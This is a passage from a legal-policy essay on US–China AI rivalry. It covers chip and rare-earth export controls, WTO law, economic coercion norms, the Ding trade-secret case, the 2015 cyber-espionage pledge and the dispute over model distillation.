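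The reply is that a state may choose what it sells. The Nicaragua embargo ruling supports this, at least where the target has other suppliers. China faces a near-monopoly, but in practice it still has a choice. It has kept building models and data centres, and its companies are developing their own chips, at greater cost and with some delay.

The critics also have to explain how the chip controls can be coercive when they come with no clear demand that China could meet to have them lifted. Coercion normally means pressing a state to do something, and the controls are meant to keep China weaker whatever policies it adopts. Britain argued in 2022 that disruptive cyber operations can be coercive without a specific demand, but its argument concerns interference with systems the victim already has. Applying it to a refusal to supply new systems would make every arms embargo suspect, including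 those that most states consider lawful.

The American reply is weaker when the seller is foreign, because a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan is not obviously America's to withhold. In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology to supply a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community objected that no rule of international law let a country govern people abroad because of the origin of the goods they held, and the administration withdrew the measure that November. Governments have protested less about chips. After American lobbying, the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, perhaps because they shared the American concern or preferred to write the rules themselves.

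The threat of consequences for countries that tolerate evasion is also closer to coercion than anything in the controls on China itself, because Washington demands that governments police their data centres as it wishes and threatens to penalise those that refuse. Malaysia could still refuse, and the United States would break no customary rule by cutting off the country's access to American chips. But if the penalty were an import restriction, Malaysia could cite the specific limits on import barriers that the United States has accepted at the WTO, and Washington would again need the security exception.

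## Chinese controls on rare earths and AI technology

China cannot yet match American chips, but it dominates the supply of several metals that chip factories and data centres need. It has used export licences to restrict such metals since 2023, and in October 2026 it proposed also restricting exports of AI technology. Parts of China's system copy the American chip controls, so it is hard to write a general rule that prohibits one country's measures but not the other's.

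### What rare earths do

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemical properties. Chipmakers polish silicon wafers with cerium oxide and coat the inside of etching chambers with yttrium compounds, which withstand corrosive plasma. Neodymium magnets drive the motors that position wafers, as well as the hard disks and cooling fans in data centres. A little dysprosium or terbium keeps those magnets strong when they get hot. Erbium amplifies the light signals in long optical fibres between data centres. The quantities are small, but a factory cannot leave these materials out, and testing a substitute can take years.

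Most rare earths are not especially scarce in the ground, but they are hard to refine. The metals occur mixed together, and separating them takes hundreds of chemical steps and leaves toxic, sometimes radioactive waste. China mines most of the world's rare earths and does more than nine-tenths of the refining, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Its share of refining is even higher for heavier elements such as dysprosium. In December 2023 China banned exports of technology for making rare-earth magnets, adding to an older ban on separation technology, so competitors must develop much of the process themselves.

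### The controls of April and October 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. The requirement applies to all destinations, and exporters must tell the commerce ministry who will use the material and for what. The ministry decides each application separately. Approvals came slowly, and in May Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run short of magnets.

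On 9 October 2025 the ministry added controls on five more elements and, for the first time, claimed control over rare-earth goods made outside China. From 1 December, a company in Germany, for example, would have needed a Chinese licence to ship certain goods to South Korea if listed Chinese rare-earth materials made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. These were chiefly magnets and sputtering targets, the pieces of metal from which chipmakers deposit thin films. The company would also have needed a licence for goods made with Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology, even if they contained no Chinese material.

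The ministry said it would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users and for companies on its control lists, along with subsidiaries in which those companies held at least half the shares. It set up a separate case-by-case review for materials going into:

- logic chips of the 14-nanometre generation or later, which include all leading AI chips;
- memory chips with 256 or more layers;
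- the equipment and materials for making either kind of chip;
- research on AI with potential military uses.

The ministry did not define "potential military uses", and almost any advanced AI model has some. The review would have let Chinese officials ask chipmakers about their customers and delay shipments whenever relations with a government worsened, though it would not by itself have stopped production in Taiwan or South Korea.

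### A copy of the American rules

The October rules' provisions on Chinese technology work like the American foreign direct product rule, which applies to chips made abroad with American tools. The American model for the 0.1 per cent test is the *de minimis* rule, under which a foreign product generally needs an American licence if controlled American content exceeds 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries. The Chinese threshold was 1/250 of the usual American one, though the United States has no minimum at all for some sensitive goods. The treatment of subsidiaries also had a recent American model, the rule on companies half-owned by listed firms. Cui notes in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* that this rule came out on 29 September 2025, ten days before the Chinese announcements.

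The two systems differ most in whom they affect. The American rules concentrate on China, a few other destinations and the places from which chips might reach them, leaving most trade among American allies alone. China's October rules would have covered shipments between any two foreign countries. They would also have been harder to enforce. American officials can trace a chip to one of a few factories and threaten to cut the factory off from American equipment. Magnets pass through many small suppliers, few of which know where the dysprosium came from. But China could withhold a supplier's next shipment until the supplier explained itself, and a manufacturer with no other source would probably have complied.

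### The truce

Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce. China suspended six of the October announcements, most of them about rare earths, until 10 November 2026, as CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025) reported. China's rule on foreign-made goods therefore never took effect. The United States cut some tariffs and suspended its rule on subsidiaries.

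The April licences stayed in place. The White House claimed in November 2025 that China would issue general licences amounting to their "de facto removal", but shipments were still a grievance ten months later, when the two presidents met in Washington. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that, after the summit, the White House said both sides were working on American concerns "with the goal of ensuring shipment levels return to appropriate levels". The statement describes a goal rather than a promise and gives no figure, date or baseline. China would not break any legal obligation by keeping shipments low.

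The leaders also extended the truce by two months, and China put its part into effect on 9 November without further explanation, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate suspension covers gallium, germanium and antimony, which are not rare earths but are also used in chips and optical equipment. China had banned their export to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ministry extended this suspension on 24 November but kept a ban on supplying American military users.

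| Chinese control | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, military clause | Civilian-military ("dual-use") goods for American military users | In force |
| December 2024, minerals clause | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, to all countries | In force |
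| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, foreign-made goods, processing technology, some battery materials | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

China still claims the right to control its goods abroad. In February 2026 it put 20 Japanese companies, including several Mitsubishi subsidiaries, on its export control list, accusing them of strengthening Japan's armed forces. The commerce ministry's notice, *商务部:将20家日本实体列入出口管制管控名单* (2026), bars foreign companies as well as Chinese ones from supplying them with dual-use goods that originate in China.

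### Model weights, training data and chip designs

Many Chinese laboratories publish their model weights, which anyone abroad can download. In July 2026 the commerce ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting such downloads and the transfer of important training data abroad, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. The ministry also wanted to keep Western buyers from acquiring advanced chip technology and promising start-ups. Accounts differ on how far officials meant to go. OODA Loop describes a plan that would still have let foreigners use the models as a service, while AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report that officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

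Closing the models off would have had drawbacks for China. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that China supports open weights partly because they help make up for its shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a common model to design for. They expected a compromise in which laboratories would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones in China.

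The draft that followed on 16 October 2026 is milder than the July discussions. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. In August 2020, China added recommendation algorithms to this catalogue, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. The new draft would ban exports of software that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code, of AI agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure, and of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Exports of a longer list of technologies would need licences. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that this list includes the design technology for some AI processors and memory chips, and models with at least 2 trillion parameters, a size that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen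 3.8-Max exceed.

The draft has wide exemptions. A Chinese company could keep selling access to a restricted model through an app or API, since the technology would stay in China, but would need a licence to install the model on a customer's computers abroad. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, explain from a ministry briefing that the draft does not cover technology already in the public domain and that new open-source releases would get near-automatic approval. So the draft largely gives up on stopping foreigners from downloading weights, though new releases would still require an application, and officials could later become slower to approve it.

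The catalogue was not final by early December, three weeks after the consultation closed. Only a duty to register is in force. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the draft, requires a company to notify the ministry before it sells or licenses a listed technology to a foreigner, or before the technology's owner comes under foreign control. The duty also covers unfinished deals. Registration gives the ministry advance notice of foreign takeovers of start-ups, which were one of its concerns in July.

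The United States has been inconsistent about whether to restrict foreign access to AI models. It never enforced the controls on model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule. In June 2026, according to Chan, the Commerce Department had Anthropic bar foreign nationals from two of the company's strongest models, then lifted the restriction. If China adopts its draft, it will have a standing licence system for large models that the United States lacks.

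### China – Rare Earths (2014)

China has already lost a case at the WTO over export restrictions on rare earths. In March 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged its export duties and quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum, and its limits on which companies could export them. A WTO panel ruled against China in March 2014, and the Appellate Body upheld the result that August.

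The duties broke a promise China made when it joined the WTO in 2001. Trade law generally lets countries tax exports, but China had agreed to abolish export duties on all but 84 listed products, and most of the metals in dispute were not on that list. China argued that the duties protected health by reducing pollution from mining. The panel held that China could not use the general exceptions in Article XX of the GATT to excuse a breach of its promise, although one panellist disagreed. The panel added that the defence would have failed anyway, because China had not shown that taxing exports was necessary to reduce pollution.

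The quotas broke Article XI, which bans export restrictions. China defended them under Article XX(g), which allows measures to conserve exhaustible resources if the government also restricts production or consumption at home. China did limit mining, but the panel found that the quotas served industrial policy, since they reserved cheap raw material for Chinese manufacturers and pushed foreign ones to move to China. An export quota does not conserve a metal that domestic factories can still use freely. China abolished the quotas in January 2015 and the export duties that May.

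China did not plead national security in that case, and no panel interpreted the security exception until 2019. China now presents its controls as security measures from the start. The April 2025 rules would probably still breach Article XI, because licences that officials grant slowly or refuse restrict exports just as quotas do. But the result would depend on the security exception in Article XXI, where China has a better argument than it had on conservation. Missiles use dysprosium magnets for steering, so refusing to supply the American armed forces closely fits the exception's provision on military supplies. A licence that lets officials check for military users before approving civilian sales is also easier to defend than the near-total refusal that the United States long applied to its best chips.

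The security defence also has weak points. The licences cover every country, including many with which China has no quarrel, so China would have to argue that buyers there might pass its metals on to foreign armies. The timing also suggests a motive other than security, since China announced the April controls two days after the American tariffs and suspended the October ones in return for trade concessions. A panel could reasonably ask why a danger to national security became tolerable once tariffs fell. The United States would face the same question about the chip sales it approved in 2025.

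The AI catalogue would be harder to challenge because Article XI covers goods, and it is unsettled whether model weights sent over the internet count as goods, services or neither.

A ruling on China's rare-earth controls could have more effect than one on American chip controls, at least if the EU or Japan brought the case. Both have agreed with China to use arbitration for appeals, so China could not use an appeal to stall a ruling in their favor, as it could if the United States won. Even a successful complaint would be slow, since the last one took almost three years to remove the quotas and chipmakers' rare-earth stocks last months at most.

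### A norm against economic coercion

Because trade law is slow and customary law hardly limits economic pressure, some governments have proposed a separate norm against economic coercion. The G7 leaders endorsed it at Hiroshima in May 2023. They expressed concern at a "disturbing rise" in attempts to exploit economic dependence to undermine other countries' policies, and set up a platform to share warnings and coordinate responses. Their statement is not binding, does not define coercion precisely and does not name China, though China was widely understood to be its target.

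The European Union turned the idea into law with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. Under Article 2, a foreign country engages in economic coercion when it applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act, and thereby interferes in their "legitimate sovereign choices". Officials must also weigh how severe the measure is, whether it is part of a pattern, and whether the foreign country has a legitimate concern that others recognise and first tried in good faith to settle the matter.

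The European Commission, the EU's executive, investigates a suspected case, normally within four months. It can then ask the Council, which represents the member governments, to determine that coercion exists. The Council decides by qualified majority, normally within eight weeks, so no single government has a veto. The Commission must then seek a settlement through talks, mediation or adjudication. If the coercion continues, it may impose tariffs, close public contracts to the country's companies, or restrict their investments and intellectual property. The response may not exceed the harm done, and a committee of member governments supervises it. If the response would break the EU's own international obligations, the EU relies on the law of countermeasures, which requires an earlier breach by the other side. A measure can meet the EU's definition of coercion without breaking international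 law, because the definition depends only on the purpose of the pressure, not on whether the target still has a choice.

The definition protects only the EU and its members, but its test can be applied to other targets. By that test, the basic American chip controls are not coercion of China, because Washington has not named anything China could do to have them lifted. China's October 2025 controls look more like coercion of the United States, because they came days after the American rule on subsidiaries and China suspended them when Washington suspended that rule. China's controls on Japan are a stronger case. In January 2026 it tightened controls on exports to Japan and openly linked them to remarks about Taiwan by the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, which it wanted withdrawn. China could answer that supplies to a foreign army are a recognised security concern.

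But the US threat in November 2026 to penalise countries that tolerate evasion of its chip controls fits the definition better than most of what China has done, because it uses trade to change other governments' policies. It is less clear whether the 2025 restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip fit. Washington gave them up in exchange for minerals, but it could have imposed them for security and only later decided to bargain with them.

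The EU definition can therefore distinguish between individual measures, but it does not separate all the Chinese controls from all the American ones. Under it, a government that permanently cuts off a rival and demands nothing is not counted as coercive, while one that offers to resume sales on certain conditions is, even though the second is usually easier to live with. The definition also misses harm to third parties. European carmakers ran short of magnets in 2025 because of a dispute between China and the United States, in which China wanted nothing in particular from most of the carmakers' governments.

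### A name for what rivals do?

Critics object, with plenty of evidence, that states call economic pressure coercion when a rival applies it and security policy when they apply it themselves. In the same Hiroshima statement that condemned coercion, the G7 leaders promised to keep advanced technology from strengthening threatening militaries, which is how the United States justifies its chip controls. China's foreign ministry responded to the G7 by calling the United States the real coercer. But in 2025 China claimed control over German magnets, after years of denouncing American "long-arm jurisdiction". In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson defended the AI catalogue by saying that all major economies control such exports and that China was following international practice.

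Governments use the idea of coercion selectively, but those that insist their own measures are not coercion still accept that coercion would be wrong, much as a state that pleads self-defence accepts the ban on force. They agree on little else, and because each side defines coercion for itself, the norm restrains nobody. China, for example, supports the UN resolutions against unilateral coercive measures, which are aimed mainly at Western sanctions, while the United States votes against them.

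The EU's definition of coercion at least commits it to a test that it could apply to an ally. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, six of them EU members, until Denmark agreed to sell Greenland. The threat clearly fit the definition. President Emmanuel Macron of France urged the EU to consider using its anti-coercion instrument, but other governments hesitated, and Trump withdrew the threat within days, before the Council had to decide whether pressure from an ally counted as coercion.

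## Theft of AI secrets and the 2015 agreement on commercial spying

A country that cannot buy advanced chips or models may try to steal the knowledge behind them, and international law does little to stop it. No treaty bans peacetime spying as such. The most direct limit the United States and China have accepted is a non-binding September 2015 promise not to hack for commercial secrets.

### What there is to steal

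Model weights are the most valuable target, because anyone who copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, listed 38 ways of attacking weights, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws. They judged that defences able to stop the most capable state attackers did not yet exist. A thief would still need many chips to offer the model to large numbers of users, and newer models would overtake it within months.

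Training methods include the choice of data, the settings of a training run and the results of failed experiments. Much of this knowledge is in employees' heads and internal messages. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI and took details of its technology, though the company believed the hacker was a private individual. Methods are harder to protect than weights because staff may lawfully take their general skills to a new employer. Chip designs are easier to define as property, and a thief needs a factory that can make the chip. Distillation raises separate legal questions.

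### The Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its AI data centres. From May 2022 to April 2023 he copied text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* gives a lower figure of more than 2,000 confidential pages.

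The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. According to the Department of Justice, he pitched investors on an AI supercomputer adapted from Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, days before leaving Google.

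The March 2024 indictment charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded it to seven counts of theft, each carrying up to 10 years in prison, and seven of economic espionage, each carrying up to 15. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026 after deliberating for three hours. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of economic espionage but upheld the theft convictions. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Both sides are appealing.

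The acquittal depended on whom Ding meant to benefit. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Chhabria had held in an earlier ruling, reported by Courthouse News, that the foreign government need not have asked for the theft or received anything. So even a conviction that survived appeal would not show that China had directed Ding.

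Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application for a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he said he would help China reach the international level in computing power. They also showed that he hoped to work with two state-controlled entities. But this evidence dated from the autumn of 2023, months after the uploads ended. Prosecutors argued that the December download was part of the same crime, but Chhabria replied that they had not presented it to the jury as a theft. In his acquittal order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He thought the evidence merely suggested that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". According to The Wire China, prosecutors also offered no evidence that Ding had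 forwarded the secrets to anyone.

The trial therefore proved a theft for private profit. It did not rule out China's involvement, because the criminal standard of proof is high and the court was examining Ding's intent rather than the actions of Chinese officials. But nothing in the public evidence would make his conduct attributable to China under international law, since applying for a state grant does not amount to acting on a state's instructions.

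American prosecutors have also struggled to convict Chinese state-owned companies of economic espionage. They accused the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua of conspiring to steal memory-chip secrets from the American company Micron, but a judge acquitted it in 2024, Daily Journal reported. In July 2026 they dropped a 15-year-old case against the steelmaker Pangang, although a man convicted in connection with the same affair was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2014, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

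Sanctions are easier to impose. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, its seed investor, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It did so under a 2023 law that penalises foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) records the law's first use, against a Russian broker, in February 2026. The law requires no criminal conviction and no link to a state. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". The United States regards such sanctions as retorsion, so it did not have to attribute the theft to anyone in government.

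### Why spying is not illegal as such

Even if Chinese officials had sent Ding to Google, it is not clear that China would have broken international law. Treaties deal with spying only in particular settings. The Hague Regulations of 1907 allow armies to gather information about the enemy in wartime, but also let them punish captured spies after a trial. The Vienna Convention of 1961 requires diplomats to use only lawful means to learn about the host country, and the host's usual remedy for a violation is to expel the diplomat. Under the law of the sea, a ship that collects information to a coastal state's detriment loses its right of innocent passage through that state's waters.

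Governments have never agreed on a general ban on spying, most likely because each wants to keep its own spies and doubts that its rivals would give up theirs. Spying also helps states check whether others are keeping arms agreements. Nearly every state makes spying against it a crime under its own law, so a captured agent may go to prison even though the government that sent them owes the targeted state nothing.

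Some lawyers think that international law positively permits spying because states have always done it. Jeffrey Smith, a former general counsel of the CIA, argued in 2007 that states in practice recognise espionage as one of their legitimate functions. But a customary rule also requires states to believe that the law allows the practice, and governments seldom claim a legal right to spy. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, President Eisenhower defended such flights as a distasteful necessity rather than a right.

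Others think international law does not regulate spying. They rely on the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the International Court of Justice's predecessor said that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. On this view, a state may spy because nothing forbids it, but its target may jam the surveillance and expel or arrest the spies.

A third group looks at how the spying is done. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber operations by an international group of legal experts, concluded that peacetime cyber-espionage is not unlawful in itself, but that the method used may be. Most of the experts thought that an agent who enters another country and plugs an infected drive into a computer there violates its sovereignty. Most also thought that copying data remotely from abroad does not violate sovereignty, however serious the loss. It could do so under France's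 stricter view of sovereignty.

The International Court of Justice came close to addressing commercial spying in a case between Timor-Leste and Australia. Timor-Leste accused Australian agents of bugging its government's offices in 2004, during talks about oil and gas under the sea between them. In December 2013 Australian officers seized papers from one of Timor-Leste's lawyers in Canberra. In March 2014 the Court ordered Australia, by 15 votes to one, not to interfere in Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. Australia returned the papers and Timor-Leste dropped the case in 2015, so the judges never ruled on the bugging.

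The view that the legality of spying depends on the means used best fits the International Court of Justice's ruling against American reconnaissance flights over Nicaragua. But it gives an odd result for AI laboratories. A Chinese officer who carried weights out of a building in California would probably put China in breach of international law, while one who copied the same weights from Beijing might not. The United States may take countermeasures if there is a breach, but is otherwise limited to retorsion and prosecution. The rule of non-intervention adds little, because it prohibits coercion and a secret theft does not coerce anyone.

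### What trade law requires

The WTO's Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), a treaty in force since 1995, covers trade secrets. Article 39 requires each member to let people and companies prevent others from acquiring, disclosing or using their secret information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Dishonest practices include breach of contract, breach of confidence, and acquisition by someone who knew of such a breach or was grossly negligent in not knowing.

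A laboratory's weights easily meet this definition unless the laboratory published them or guarded them carelessly. Article 39 therefore requires China to give Google a way to sue Zhisuan in a Chinese court.

But the article does not explicitly bar governments from stealing secrets abroad. The duty is usually read as concerning the remedies that each state offers in its own territory, though one can argue that a government that steals secrets is failing to protect them. TRIPS also does not require members to punish trade-secret theft as a crime, since it requires criminal penalties only for wilful trademark counterfeiting and copyright piracy on a commercial scale.

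The United States has not tested the broader argument. In March 2018 its trade representative accused China of stealing secrets through hacking, among other practices, but the WTO complaint that followed dealt only with technology licensing. The United States responded to the hacking with tariffs. In the January 2020 trade deal, China agreed to count electronic intrusion as a form of trade-secret theft and to make such theft easier to prove, but again the promise concerned cases in Chinese courts.

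### The promise of September 2015

The 2015 promise addressed governments' own conduct. In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant traced thefts from 141 organisations to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five of the unit's officers for hacking American nuclear, steel and solar companies. China denied the charges and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues.

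President Obama raised the pressure in April 2015 with an order allowing the Treasury to freeze the assets of foreign hackers and of companies that knowingly used stolen secrets. At the end of August, *The Washington Post* reported that officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi Jinping was due in Washington within weeks, and sanctions would have spoiled the visit. He sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate, and the administration held back the sanctions.

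On 25 September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, to hold ministerial talks twice a year and to set up a hotline. The agreement did not provide for inspections or penalties, though Obama said he would still use sanctions if necessary.

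The 2015 agreement does not cover secrets that a recruited employee memorises or carries out on paper, or hackers who work without official knowledge. It also leaves both governments free to spy for national security, which the Americans wanted as much as the Chinese did. Earlier that year, hackers widely believed to be Chinese had taken the records of about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said that American spies would have done the same given the chance.

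The pledge and the American law on economic espionage also differ on who must benefit. Ding's case shows how far the available rules diverge:

| Rule | Whose conduct counts | Intended beneficiary | Outcome in the Ding case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on trade-secret theft | Anyone's | Anyone except the owner | Convicted |
| US law on economic espionage | Anyone's | A foreign government or a body it controls | Acquitted, under appeal |
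| US trade-secret sanctions | Foreigners who steal or knowingly benefit | Anyone | Five Chinese companies sanctioned |
| 2015 pledge | A government's, including knowing support | Companies or commercial sectors | No state role shown |

Britain agreed on similar terms with China in October 2015. In November the leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, declared at Antalya in Turkey that no country should conduct or support such theft. The declaration was non-binding, but it established a shared norm, at least on paper, among states that included Russia and India.

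### Did the theft stop?

The best-known evidence is *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report by FireEye, the security company that by then owned Mandiant. FireEye examined 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. The monthly number fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten by the spring of 2016. At least 13 groups were still breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

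FireEye could count only the break-ins it noticed, mostly through its work for clients, so a drop in its count could mean that hackers had become stealthier rather than stopped. Its figures also mixed commercial theft with spying for national security, which the pledge allowed. In October 2015 CrowdStrike, a competitor, reported that hackers linked to China had tried to enter the networks of seven American technology and drug companies, beginning the day after the pledge was announced. CrowdStrike said it had blocked the attempts, so it could not show what the hackers meant to take.

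American intelligence agencies broadly confirmed the decline in their public threat assessment of February 2018, which said that Chinese cyber activity was well below its level before the pledge. It also said that most detected operations against private industry targeted defence contractors, which are usually spied on for security reasons, or communications and technology firms.

By the end of 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the 2015 agreement. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that November that China had gone well beyond its bounds. In December the Justice Department indicted two men for hacking more than 45 technology companies and government agencies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Britain said the campaign broke China's commitments to Britain and to the G20. China denied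 the accusations, and no court has tried the two men. Even so, the range of companies, which included makers of oil-drilling and factory equipment, is hard to explain by national security spying alone.

### Why the numbers fell

FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it. The timing better fits the indictment of the five army officers. The officers were unlikely to stand trial, but the indictment named them, published their photographs and showed how much American investigators could see. The threat of sanctions in 2015 put Chinese companies' money at risk.

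Changes inside China also fit the timing. Xi was cracking down on corruption in the army, where some hackers had reportedly been selling stolen secrets on the side, and had begun planning to reorganise the military. On 31 December 2015 the army moved its hacking units into a new Strategic Support Force. Much of the spying on foreign companies passed to the Ministry of State Security, which used private contractors and hid its work better than the army had. This helps explain why the theft American officials described in 2018 came largely from the ministry, whereas the army had been the main culprit in 2013.

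FireEye credited a mixture of Chinese reforms, public exposure and American pressure. The counts cannot show how much each contributed. Most likely, exposure and reorganisation began the fall, and the threat of sanctions and the pledge deepened it for a year or two. The pledge probably did more to define what China would stop doing than to cause the change. After the United States imposed broad tariffs in 2018, China had less to lose by ignoring the pledge.

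### Frontier models

The line between commercial and security spying was always contested. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency had spied on Huawei and on Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company. The United States answered that it did not pass foreign companies' secrets to American companies. The Chinese government owns many of the country's largest companies, so it had little reason to accept that distinction before 2015.

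The 2015 pledge prohibits theft intended to give companies a commercial advantage. That test was already hard to apply to jet engines, since a stolen design could help build both airliners and fighters. Civilian and military engines are at least different machines, whereas a frontier model can use the same weights to write advertisements for a shop and find software flaws for an intelligence service. A government that stole those weights could truthfully say that it wanted to measure a rival's abilities, look for weaknesses or equip its own cyber forces. Because the pledge depends on intent, the government could nearly always point to a security purpose at the time of the theft.

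American policy makes that defence easier. The United States justifies its chip controls by treating the lead in AI as a matter of national security, so China could describe the theft of an American model as security spying. The United States could make the same claim about an operation against a Chinese laboratory.

The distinction still has some use after the theft. If an intelligence service keeps stolen weights for itself, the pledge does not apply. If it gives them to a company that sells access to the model, it has plainly helped that company compete. Investigators who could examine both sets of weights might detect the copying, because the numbers would match closely. Detection would be much harder if the company kept its weights private, or if the service passed on only training methods. The distinction is also still useful for secrets with little security value, such as a laboratory's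 prices and customer lists.

No one seems to have publicly proposed renewing the pledge for AI in 2025 or 2026. The American government has concentrated on defence and punishment. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for work with developers against hackers and disloyal insiders, and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the White House has since promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The channel that the two presidents agreed on in September 2026 is for warnings about AI incidents and does not limit theft. A renewed pledge would have to cover recruited insiders explicitly and forbid governments from passing stolen weights to companies, whatever their reason for taking them. Washington would also need something to offer in return, as it had in 2015, when it could still hold back its first sanctions.

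## The dispute over distillation

A company can learn a good deal from a rival's AI model without stealing any files, by asking the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. Developers call this distillation. Since early 2026, American companies and officials have accused Chinese laboratories of doing it covertly and on an industrial scale, and some officials call it theft. China responds that distillation is normal practice and that the accusation has no legal basis.

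### How a student model learns

The model that gives the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Suppose a developer asks a strong model when a train will arrive if it leaves at 3:40 and takes 95 minutes. The teacher replies that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, that an hour after 3:40 is 4:40, and that the train therefore arrives at 5:15. The developer then trains a weaker model on the question and answer, adjusting its weights so that it gives each word of the answer a slightly higher probability. One example changes the student very little, but after many thousands it starts to solve new timetable problems in the same steps.

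Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised distillation in 2015. They trained the student model to imitate the probabilities the teacher model gave to every possible answer, which carry more information than the answer alone. Outsiders seldom see those probabilities, so they train the student on the teacher's text. They can also have the teacher write practice problems or mark the student's work.

Even small amounts of text can be useful for distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They had a cheaper OpenAI model translate the answers, then used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

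Most distillation is uncontroversial. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost customers less, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published small versions of its R1 model. It had made them by training open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples.

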